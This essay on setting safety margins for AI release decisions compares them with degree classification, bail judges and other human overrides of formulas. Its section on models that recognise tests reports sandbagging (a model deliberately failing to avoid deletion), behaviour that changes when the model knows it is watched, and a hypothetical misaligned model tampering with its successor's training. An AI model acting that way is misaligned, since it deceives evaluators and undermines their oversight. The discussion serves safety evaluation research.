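The margin is easy to calculate from r, but nobody knows r well. Laws in California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a missed danger leads to $1 billion in damage and a false alarm costs a developer $50 million in delay. Then r is 20. If only one missed danger in ten led to an attack on that scale, r would be 2, and the margin would shrink from about 3.2 points to 0.8. Counting lives as well as damage could make r much larger.

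Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to estimate such costs. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. Even their starting figures are uncertain. They put the present annual cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a threshold at all. According to the Frontier Model Forum, aviation regulators could do better because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, while an advanced AI model may fail in a way nobody has seen.

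The ratio also depends on values. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some people would rather accept unnecessary audits of safe companies, while others would rather let some dangerous ones escape close scrutiny. A developer that chooses its own r will naturally give more weight to delays, which it bears itself, than to harm that mostly falls on other people. This is a reason for someone outside the company to choose the ratio, or at least to see it.

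However r is chosen, the developer can use it to set and publish a margin before testing the model, so nobody has to override anything to be cautious. If the margin already reflects how bad each kind of error is, accepting only corrections that raise a score counts the same caution twice. Staff should therefore correct for memorised answers, such as the three behind the disputed score of 52, as readily as for crashed tools, and then apply the margin to the corrected score.

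One-sided checking remains a risk and can have a large effect. Suppose a model's true level is 71, one point over the threshold, and the test error has a standard deviation of 2. A single test puts the model over the threshold 69 per cent of the time. If the developer repeats the test whenever the model scores 70 or more and keeps the lower score, the chance falls to 48 per cent. The retesting policy causes this drop, even though each test is sound. Allowing only cautious corrections would prevent it, as would a rule that staff must check high and low scores equally thoroughly.

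### Where students and models differ

A large university classifies thousands of students a year, so it can estimate the mean and spread of their marks quite accurately. A developer has only a few models, each usually more capable than the last, so it has to guess the group mean in Kelley's formula, and that mean may be on the other side of the threshold from the measured score. If the developer had good reason to expect a new model to score about 75, with the same spread and error as before, a measured 69 would give an estimated level of 69.6 and a 42 per cent chance that the true level is over 70, compared with 23 per cent when the mean was 65. For a model from a fast-improving series, a low score is more likely to be an underestimate, so regression toward the mean becomes an argument for caution.

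A university can also tolerate a steady rate of mistakes that an AI developer can't. A few dozen undeserved firsts a year each do only a little harm. But if one mistaken release could cause a disaster, a developer's average over many releases matters little, so the developer has reason to use a much higher cost ratio.

The margin also depends on how the company releases the model. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, or add filters when a danger appears, but it can't recall published weights, because anyone may have copied them. Anterola and colleagues account for this by giving each form of release a multiplier for the harm it could do. Ordinary public access through the company's service counts as 1, access for approved users less than 1, and open weights potentially more than 1, because people can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. If open weights multiplied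 the harm by five, a cost ratio of 19 would become 95 and the margin would widen from 3.1 points to 4.4. The same test result could then justify ordinary public access but rule out open weights.

A release decision may also come too late. A degree class has no effect until the board awards it, but staff may use a model inside the company for months before the final tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could do serious harm during that time, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. A developer that applies its margin only to the release decision has no margin during this internal use.

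Methods that suit a borderline student can also fail badly on a model. A median keeps one terrible module from deciding a student's class, but it also hides one very high score. Suppose a model scores 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90 on tests of five separate dangerous abilities, with a threshold of 50 for each. Its median of 30 is below the threshold, but the 90 matters more. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly warns that a system trained on particular kinds of data may be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores. For this reason, developers set a separate threshold for each ability. But separate thresholds produce more false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent.

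A median can mislead within a single ability too. Anterola and colleagues describe a cyberattack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If a model has a 90 per cent chance at each of five steps, it completes the attack 59 per cent of the time. If its chance at one step falls to 10 per cent, it succeeds less than 7 per cent of the time, although its median is still 90 per cent. The median then overstates the danger if the model works alone. A skilled attacker who could always complete the weak step would raise the chance to about 66 per cent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that a developer may underestimate the risk if its tests don't properly account for expert attackers.

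### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that errors average out to zero, but an AI model may notice a test and behave differently. This biases every result in the same direction, and repeating the test won't remove the bias. With r = 19, a developer acts on a measured score of 67.1 or higher, and so has about a 93 per cent chance of catching a model whose true level is exactly 70. If the model underperforms by three points whenever it recognises a test, that chance falls to about 48 per cent.

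Students who know they are taking an exam have a reason to do their best, but a model that knows it is being tested could have a reason to do badly. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

Current models are quite good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Models may recognise fewer tests when nobody asks them to look. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’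 safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

Recognising a test does harm when it changes a model's behaviour, which it sometimes does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the records in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides one estimate from a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a version of the same model. Fable took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at one task, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by mentioning that the task measured behaviour.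 This result is tentative and comes from a single artificial task, but a bias of that size would exceed any ordinary safety margin.

Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and all six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved its results in the opposite direction from a wrong one. A developer therefore has to measure the effect of test recognition for each kind of test instead of adding the same few points to every score.

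Deliberate failure on a test is hard to detect. Someone who knows nothing should score about as well as chance on a multiple-choice test, so a score well below chance suggests that the person is avoiding answers they know are right. Psychologists use this to catch patients who fake memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this check could miss them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, starts from real conversations with earlier models, which gives a new model less reason to suspect a test. This should work well for everyday behaviour but will help less with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, because few ordinary conversations require the abilities involved.

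## Whether people who override a rule decide better than the rule

Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The doctor should ignore the formula. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave this example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and researchers still use "broken leg" to mean a decisive fact that a formula leaves out.

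The doctor is certain that the leg is broken, and a broken leg nearly always keeps people at home. Broken legs are also so rare that nobody would have thought to include them in the formula. Most of what people notice about a case is weaker evidence. An examiner may feel that the student with 69 thinks like a first-class student, but another examiner might disagree, and whatever gave that impression has probably already raised her marks.

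Someone who treats such impressions as broken legs can easily do worse than the formula. Suppose the formula is right in 80 cases out of 100, and two of its 20 mistakes are real broken legs. A person who overrides only those two gets 82 right. Suppose another person also overrides 18 other cases, in which the formula is as reliable as usual. Those extra overrides correct about three mistakes but reverse about 15 correct predictions, so this person gets only about 71 right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override makes sense only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right.

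People see too many cases as exceptions to a rule, partly because every case is unusual in some way. Most students have an odd mark somewhere, and most AI models fail a few tasks for reasons that look accidental. A striking detail about one case can also feel more informative than an average over thousands of others. People who wrongly override a rule may never find out that they were wrong.

### Judgement against formulas

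*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining the same information. In the clinical method, people think it over and perhaps discuss it with colleagues, as a board of examiners does. In the mechanical method, they apply a fixed procedure, such as a weighted mean.

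Four years later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical predictions were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The two methods often did about equally well, but a formula is cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

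People who can override a formula often do worse than the formula, even though they see its answer first and should do at least as well by accepting it whenever they have nothing to add. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. Comparing a formula with people who work without it doesn't settle whether to allow overrides, because those people can't see the formula's answer.

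People seem to override algorithmic advice in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which found that people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insights were more valuable and too little when those insights were less valuable.

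### Exceptions in hiring

The best evidence about overrides comes from real decisions with measurable results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and were encouraged to use it, but could still hire the applicants they preferred.

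The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. Half of them left within 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training. After a location began using the test, its new hires stayed about 25 per cent longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

The researchers then calculated how often each of 445 managers hired against the test. For each person a manager hired, they counted one exception for every unhired applicant with a better colour. The manager's exception rate was the total divided by the largest total possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. She has hired a yellow ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, three for each, so her exception rate is one-third. The average rate in the study was 22 per cent.

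Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, even among managers at the same location who chose from similar applicants. They estimate that workers would stay about 15 per cent longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th). If managers made exceptions only because they knew a lot about the applicants, those who made more should have hired better workers, so poor judgement probably explains some of the exceptions.

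This comparison does not show whether a manager's first few exceptions were good. The researchers mention a cap on exceptions as a possible policy, which would at least force managers to save them for their strongest cases.

It also leaves out the applicants whom nobody hired, so the firm can't tell whether a rejected green would have stayed longer than the yellow it hired. Hoffman and colleagues partly filled this gap with applicants whom a manager had passed over one month but who started work later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although that estimate is imprecise. Compared with reds hired as exceptions, passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. Applicants who eventually got a job may differ from those who never did, but these results are consistent with the comparison between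 managers.

The managers might have been looking for something other than loyalty, such as speed. For about a quarter of hires, the researchers also had each worker's output per hour, and they found no sign that exceptions improved it. A more serious weakness is that they didn't know who had turned down a job. A manager who hired a yellow only after every green had refused would appear to have made an exception. The results held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many greens as jobs, where managers were less likely to have run out of willing greens.

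The kind of jobs studied limits how far the finding applies. The researchers caution that a manager's impressions may be worth more in skilled or complex work. They cite a study by Li and Agha in which reviewers of scientific proposals added valuable information that the applicants' CVs and other measures had missed. Judging a dissertation is much more like reviewing a proposal than hiring a data-entry clerk.

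### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

The missing-outcome problem is harder to solve in criminal courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have missed the court date or committed another crime if released. A judge who detains too many people therefore sees no evidence of the mistake.

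Researchers can't simply estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants from those of similar defendants whom judges released. Two men may look identical in the court's records, but the judge may have detained one because of something the records don't show. Such unrecorded information might justify an override, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that it makes the missing outcomes harder to deal with.

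Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

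The researchers first had to separate a judge's skill at assessing risk from her strictness. A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends may agree with it about who is riskiest but worry more about crime. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, then reflected how well she had chosen whom to release.

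The same method would work for a board of examiners. If a board moved up 24 of the 103 students just below a first in the previous section's illustrative year group, a fair test would compare them with the 24 students in that zone who had the highest averages. Otherwise a board could seem to choose badly only because it moved up many students.

The researchers still had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so that each judge saw similar defendants. Suppose that among people with low scores, one judge releases 80 per cent and 12 per cent of those released misbehave, while another releases 90 per cent and 13 per cent misbehave. Extending the line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives 14 per cent, which estimates the misbehaviour rate if the whole group were released,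 including the people whom real judges detained. The researchers repeated this at many different score cutoffs.

The result depends heavily on that extension of the line. Without using the random assignment, the researchers could only assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Extending the line in different ways gave similar results.

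On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm, but they number only about six and the estimates were too imprecise to identify them reliably, so *Man and machine* treats the evidence about how they did it as suggestive. Still, the result is evidence against both trusting experts across the board and claiming that nobody can improve on a good formula.

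### Overrides of offenders' risk levels

Probation officers' overrides provide a third test, with fewer missing outcomes. An override usually changes how closely someone is supervised but leaves him free, so researchers can check whether police arrested him again.

In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. A tool scored each person on 15 predictors of reoffending and assigned one of four risk levels. Officers changed the level for 10.6 per cent of them, nearly always to a higher one. These cautious overrides made the levels much less informative.

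| Risk level | Rearrested within two years, by the tool's level | Rearrested within two years, by the level after overrides | People the tool placed there | People there after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low to moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

The table covers only people whose risk level an officer changed. The rearrest rate rose steeply over the first three of the original levels, but after the overrides it was the same for moderate and high. A standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.56. It gives the chance that someone who was rearrested had a higher risk level than someone who wasn't, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5.

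Some of the loss in accuracy came from a policy rather than from officers' own judgement. Nearly half of the overrides followed a policy for people with convictions for sex offences, and officers put 93 per cent of that group in the highest level, which is close to applying a rule. Accuracy within the group fell from 0.66 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. Where officers used their own discretion, accuracy fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

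Closer supervision might also have prevented some crimes, which would make a correct override look wrong. Cohen and colleagues doubt this because the overall rearrest rate was 15 per cent under both sets of levels, but the rates had to match because both sets contain the same people. A more helpful earlier study of the same system, which they also cite, found that people whose level officers had changed reoffended about as often as others with the same original level. Either the officers were wrong to think these people more dangerous, or the extra supervision happened to cancel out the extra danger.

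An officer could defend these overrides, even if they are less accurate, by arguing that missing a dangerous person is worse than watching a harmless one. Under the previous section's rule for weighing the two errors, close supervision of someone with a 7 per cent chance of rearrest makes sense if a missed rearrest is at least 13 times as bad as needless supervision. That may be a reasonable view of serious crimes, but it would apply to everyone with a 7 per cent chance, and officers left most people in the low level where they were.

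Lenient overrides have not clearly done better. In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, Guay and Parent (2018) studied 3,646 Canadian offenders and found that upward and downward overrides produced different results. Cohen and colleagues report that assessors in that study lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93, and that the new levels predicted reoffending less well than the old ones. In *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) found that youth workers overrode the tool for 32.5 per cent of 597 young offenders in Quebec, mostly raising the risk level, and that this did not improve accuracy.

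Officers also have something like a borderline zone. In a sample of 1,259 young people, *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* found overrides more common among those near the top of the moderate level. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, found that overrides among 15,744 Quebec offenders were rare and concentrated in a few combinations of characteristics. This supports Grayson's argument that familiar reasons for overriding belong in the rule, where someone could also check whether they predict anything.

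### Information that the rule lacks

The good bail judges differed from the rest mostly in their use of information that the algorithm didn't have. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the measures it used. They also had similar years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also paid too much attention to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

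The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so all of them had most of the useful facts in writing, and using those facts took no special intuition about people. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to consider the facts that the better judges used. A court could presumably also add some of those facts to the algorithm, which would leave less for a good judge to correct.

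People can also notice that a score is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a child-protection hotline whose software sometimes displayed an incorrect risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. This is probably the clearest published case of people finding real "broken legs", meaning facts that justify overriding a rule. It resembles the example in which a crashed tool led to the model's score of 47.

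A board of examiners can have information of this kind, for example if it learns that an exam paper was faulty or if an external examiner has read a dissertation closely. But the usual reasons for moving up the student with 69 only reuse the marks already counted in her average. Similarly, the federal probation officers' most common reason for a discretionary override was substance abuse, which the tool had already scored.

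A release committee is better placed on this point because it can read the records of each test and knows how hard staff tried to draw out the model's abilities. But it also knows when a competitor plans to launch and how much a delay would cost, which have no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. Like the judges, its members would need to separate the relevant information from the irrelevant.

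A recommendation can also influence the people who decide whether to override it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, and Albright thinks this may be because it changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge who follows official advice can share the blame if things go wrong. Similarly, a label of "below threshold" could make it easier for a committee to release a model and harder for one member to argue for waiting.

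### Practice and feedback

Practice gives people a chance to learn, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each in the data, and most still did worse than the algorithm. They could find out what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the workers they chose, which Hoffman and colleagues think gave them fewer chances to correct mistaken beliefs.

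None of these studies tested whether faster feedback would have improved the overrides, so the case for it is indirect. The benefits of the hiring test appeared to grow over time, perhaps because managers learned how to use it. Forecasting tournaments, where every question eventually has a known answer, have produced people who are consistently good at telling useful information from noise.

Public scrutiny can change how often people override a rule without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their old habits. The election gave them a stronger reason to avoid blame but no new information about which defendants were dangerous.

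Boards of examiners get some practice at judging borderline candidates. A department with 100 finalists, in the same proportions as the illustrative year group, would have about ten students just below a first each year, plus others at the lower boundaries. But the board almost never learns whether it was right about any of them. Following the graduates' careers wouldn't settle it, since a first may itself help a student get a better job, which would make the board's decision look right even if it was wrong.

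A university could get better evidence by asking examiners from outside the university to read borderline students' work without knowing which students the board had moved up. If the examiners rated those students no higher than the other borderline students, the board's discretion would be adding little. The test would still compare one set of judgements with another, but the second set would be independent of the first.

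A release committee gets little practice, because it judges few models and each is different. It also learns little from outcomes. If every wrongly released model had a 5 per cent chance of causing a visible disaster, a company could release ten of them and still have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. Its leaders might well conclude that their judgement was excellent. If they withhold a model, they never find out whether it would have caused harm.

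A committee can get much quicker feedback on the narrower question of whether it judged the model's abilities correctly, because the company can retest the model with better methods whether or not it was released. OpenAI's suspicion about Astra in August 2026 was confirmed within weeks. Staff can check a correction for a crashed tool by rerunning the failed tasks the next day, and a correction for memorised answers by testing the model on new questions of the same difficulty.

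To learn how good its overrides are, the company would have to retest models whose scores it accepted as well as those whose scores it corrected. If it retested only the corrected ones, it would learn how often its corrections were mistaken, but not how often it had accepted a score it should have corrected.

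## Whether discretion drifts toward the favourable result in universities and schools

A board of examiners or a release committee could make decisions that each look sensible but that, over many years, favour the result it prefers. AI developers have made too few decisions for anyone to detect such a pattern. Universities have made millions, and the share of English graduates with a first has nearly doubled since 2011. Examiners may have become more generous, but students may also have improved, and many universities have changed the formulas that turn marks into degree classes.

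### The rise in firsts

The Office for Students' *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026) covers UK students who started full-time degrees at 142 English universities and colleges. In 2010-11, 15.8 per cent of these graduates got a first. The share rose every year to a peak of 37.7 per cent in 2020-21, during the pandemic, then fell for three years to 28.8 per cent in 2023-24. The share getting a lower second fell from 28.2 to 19.6 per cent over the whole period, so the upper-second boundary has also become easier to reach.

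The fall may now have stopped. Croft's *New statistics for 2024/25 academic year show overall decrease in student numbers* (2026) quotes national statistics showing that 30 per cent of first degrees from UK universities in 2024/25 were firsts, one percentage point more than the year before. Those figures include overseas students and the rest of the UK, so they aren't a direct continuation of the English series. Pflanz's *Subject to change*, a November 2026 report for the Higher Education Policy Institute, puts the UK share of firsts at 27.8 per cent in 2025, up from 20.6 per cent in 2015.

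The regulator tries to estimate how much of the English rise was to be expected. It calculates how likely a student was to get a first in 2010-11, given her university, subject, entry qualifications and age, and applies those chances to later graduates. By this method, 17.7 per cent of the 2023-24 graduates should have got firsts. In fact 28.8 per cent did, which leaves 11.1 points "unexplained". The figure reported in headlines, that nearly 40 per cent of firsts have no statistical explanation, is 11.1 divided by 28.8.

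| Year | Share with a first | Share the regulator would expect | Unexplained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010-11 | 15.8% | 15.9% | −0.1 |
| 2014-15 | 23.2% | 17.0% | 6.2 |
| 2018-19 | 29.4% | 16.0% | 13.4 |
| 2020-21 | 37.7% | 15.8% | 21.9 |
| 2023-24 | 28.8% | 17.7% | 11.1 |

Unexplained results may still be deserved. The regulator accepts that better teaching could account for the difference, and its data omit some things that plainly matter, such as auditions and portfolios. Kernohan, writing on Wonkhe in January 2026, notes that Goldsmiths, which chooses many of its students by portfolio, comes near the top of the list for unexplained firsts and upper seconds. He also reports that the regulator removed the standard errors from its published data because of a problem in calculating them. Without them, outsiders can't judge how precise the estimates are.

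Academics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Rise in firsts at some English providers 'unexplained', warns OfS* (2026) have other objections. Robertas Zubrickas, an economist at Bath, thinks that changes in the make-up of classes and the spread of ability could naturally produce unexplained rises. Paul Ashwin of Lancaster argues that grade inflation is a meaningful idea only within a particular degree programme. At the University of Buckingham, firsts rose from 17 to 52 per cent, and the regulator can't explain 73 per cent of them. The university credits its small-group teaching, but the regulator's method can't show whether it is right.

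These are good reasons not to accuse any one university based on these figures, but they are weaker reasons to doubt the national trend. The unexplained part grew by about two points a year for most of the decade before the pandemic, so a better statistical model could explain that growth only by including something about the students that changed just as steadily. Teaching might also have improved at that rate.

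The share of firsts rose by 8.3 percentage points in two years during the pandemic, then fell by 8.9 in three. Jim Dickinson, an associate editor at Wonkhe, describes the "no detriment" policies that universities introduced at the time. Some guaranteed students a class no lower than their earlier marks indicated, and others let them count only their best marks. Many universities later withdrew these policies. Universities had also cancelled in-person teaching and exams, so the policies may not account for the whole rise, but the share of firsts can clearly move a long way without students becoming much better or worse.

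### Better work, softer marking and changed rules

*UK degree algorithms* (Allen, 2018) separates two things that people call grade inflation. In mark inflation, work of the same quality gets a higher mark than it used to. In classification inflation, the same marks lead to a higher class because the university has changed its rules. Improvement in students' work is a third possible cause of the rise, and the national figures combine all three.

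The effect of the rules is the easiest to isolate, because a researcher can put one set of marks through several formulas. *Degree algorithms, grade inflation and equity* (Allen, 2018) does this with three years of marks from a medium-sized degree programme. Between 16 and 32 per cent of the students would have got firsts, depending on the formula. One student's final result ranged from 66.69, an upper second, to 70.72, a first. In similar studies that Allen reviews, between 15 and 38 per cent of students would have changed class under a different formula.

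The gap between 16 and 32 is wider than the whole national rise between 2010-11 and 2023-24. But these figures come from the strictest and most generous formulas for one programme, and universities as a group would have had to switch from the strictest to the most generous to produce a rise that large. Allen's result shows that rules could have a large effect, but measuring their actual effect would require a record of which universities changed which rules, and when.

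In a 2015 Higher Education Academy survey, which the Office for Students quotes, about half of the senior quality officers who had the relevant information said their institution had changed its degree algorithm in the previous five years. They said the aim was to avoid disadvantaging their students compared with those at similar institutions. Allen thinks such changes were the main cause of the rise in higher degree classes.

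Each change may have been fair to the university's own students, who would otherwise have competed for jobs against graduates with the same marks and a better degree class. But each also gave other universities a reason to be as generous, and the regulator fears an "inflationary spiral". AI developers face the same problem when they judge a release against what competitors already offer.

Telling softer marking apart from better work is much harder. Examiners would have to mark old and new essays together without knowing which year each came from, and few universities keep enough old work to do this on a large scale. A committee that oversees standards across UK universities concluded in 2018 that inflation or improvement "is nearly impossible to demonstrate concretely one way or another".

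Pflanz's comparison of subjects bears indirectly on whether discretion drifts toward the favourable result. The combined share of firsts and upper seconds rose by more than ten percentage points in applied sciences, creative arts and computing, but by less than three in highly quantitative sciences. In-person exams typically account for at least 90 per cent of the marks in core mathematics and physics modules at leading research universities. Pflanz infers that assessment methods explain part of the difference, and that some subjects have had more inflation than others.

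That seems plausible, since an examiner has less room to be generous when marking a proof than when marking a portfolio. Degree algorithms probably don't explain all of the difference either, because most universities apply much the same formula to every subject. But the subjects whose shares rose most had tended to start with the lowest shares, so they had more room to rise, and their teaching may have had more room to improve.

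### How little of the rise anyone has traced to borderline cases

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the national rise came from examiners raising students who were just below a boundary. Dickinson, who compared the published rules of more than 150 universities, estimates that borderline rules move up perhaps 3 to 5 per cent of students at each boundary. He gets the upper figure by assuming that 10 per cent of students are close to a boundary and that universities move up half of them. The illustrative year group in the discussion of marking error gave a similar figure for the same reason, and neither calculation is a measurement.

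Even a correct estimate would show how many students benefit in a given year, not how much that number has grown. A rule that lifts each year's share of firsts by the same four points does not make the share rise over time. Suppose, unrealistically, that no university moved anyone up in 2010-11 and that every university was moving 5 per cent of its students up to a first by 2023-24. Borderline rules would then account for 5 points of the 13-point rise. Many universities had such rules long before 2010, so the real contribution is probably a good deal smaller.

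The timing also counts against the idea that lenient boards caused the rise in firsts. Universities UK's two surveys suggest that fewer boards helped make borderline decisions in 2020 than in 2017. Over roughly the same period, before the pandemic, the share of firsts rose from 27.2 to 29.4 per cent. Some boards may have become more generous as others lost their powers, and the automatic rules that replaced boards may have moved up more students than the boards did, as Glasgow's examiners suspected had happened there. Either way, the national figures give no good reason to think examiners' case-by-case judgement was the main cause.

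### Three universities under investigation

The regulator opened investigations into three universities in September 2022 and published its findings in November 2025. It found all three at increased risk of breaching its requirement that degrees reflect students' knowledge and skills. Two had breached it by introducing more generous degree algorithms but had already corrected them, so the regulator took no further action. The third, Teesside University, had not breached it, but its case shows in unusual detail how one kind of leniency can replace another.

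According to the Office for Students' *Teesside University compliance relating to assessment and awards*, from 2004 the university calculated each student's result in two ways and awarded the higher class. One was an average of the last two years, weighted 30 to 70, and the other used the final year alone. A board could also move up a student within two points of a boundary if at least half of the student's final-year credits were in the higher class. Under the regulations, "Discretion should always be exercised to the benefit of the student", so boards could not drift toward favourable overrides because no other kind was allowed.

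In 2014-15 the university abolished this borderline discretion. At the same time it began leaving the lowest 20 credits from each of the two years out of the average, and it added a third route to a higher class, based on counting final-year credits. To test the effect, the regulator applied the old and new rules to the marks of 1,550 students from 2021-22. The share with a first or upper second was 79.5 per cent under the old rules and 81.4 per cent under the new ones, an increase the regulator judged too small to be statistically significant.

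The actual share at Teesside rose by about six points between 2014-15 and 2015-16. If the new rules had much the same effect when applied to the marks from that time, they would explain roughly a third of the rise. The rest must then have come from higher marks, whether because students did better or markers became more generous.

The modelling also helps to show the most that the borderline rule could have added. The plain two-year average, with no marks left out and no borderline adjustment, would have given 72.4 per cent of these students a first or upper second. The old rules gave 79.5 per cent. Assuming that the regulator's modelling moved up everyone who met the borderline criteria, the second calculation and the borderline rule together added about 7 percentage points, and the borderline rule's share could be anything up to that. When Teesside dropped the rule, leaving out the weakest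 marks was enough to bring the share of students getting a first or upper second on the average alone back to exactly 79.5 per cent, and the other routes took the total slightly higher.

The regulator calls two practices "inherently inflationary": leaving out only the lowest marks, and awarding the best result from several calculations. Neither can lower a student's class. Teesside looked at 56 institutions and found that 30 left out some marks. All 30 left out the lowest, and none left out the highest. Teesside told the regulator that it had kept its own practices partly because others still used them.

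By the same reasoning, a borderline rule is inflationary because it moves students up and hardly ever down, but the regulator did not add it to the list. Dickinson suspects the regulator wanted to avoid a fight over academic judgement. He thinks it could have argued that a borderline rule treats students with the same average inconsistently. The regulator might reply that a rule for students within two points of a boundary affects fewer people than one that drops everybody's worst marks. That is true at most universities, but it depends on how wide the zone is and how easy the criterion is to meet, and a university can change both.

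### Pressure in other places

Universities had until 31 July 2026 to tell the regulator if they meant to keep either practice. That week, Dickinson described on Wonkhe what he had been hearing from universities, which he called "anecdote rather than data". Besides widening their borderline zones, some were apparently giving more weight to the final year or becoming more forgiving about failed modules. With any of these changes, a university could drop the practice the regulator had named and still keep its share of firsts.

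He was more worried about pressure on marking. If the formula can no longer compensate for a bad module and nobody wants the number of firsts to collapse in a single year, staff may write softer mark schemes, moderate more generously or come to share an informal idea of how many firsts there should be. Students and regulators can object to a published rule, but they would find it much harder to prove that markers had become slightly more lenient.

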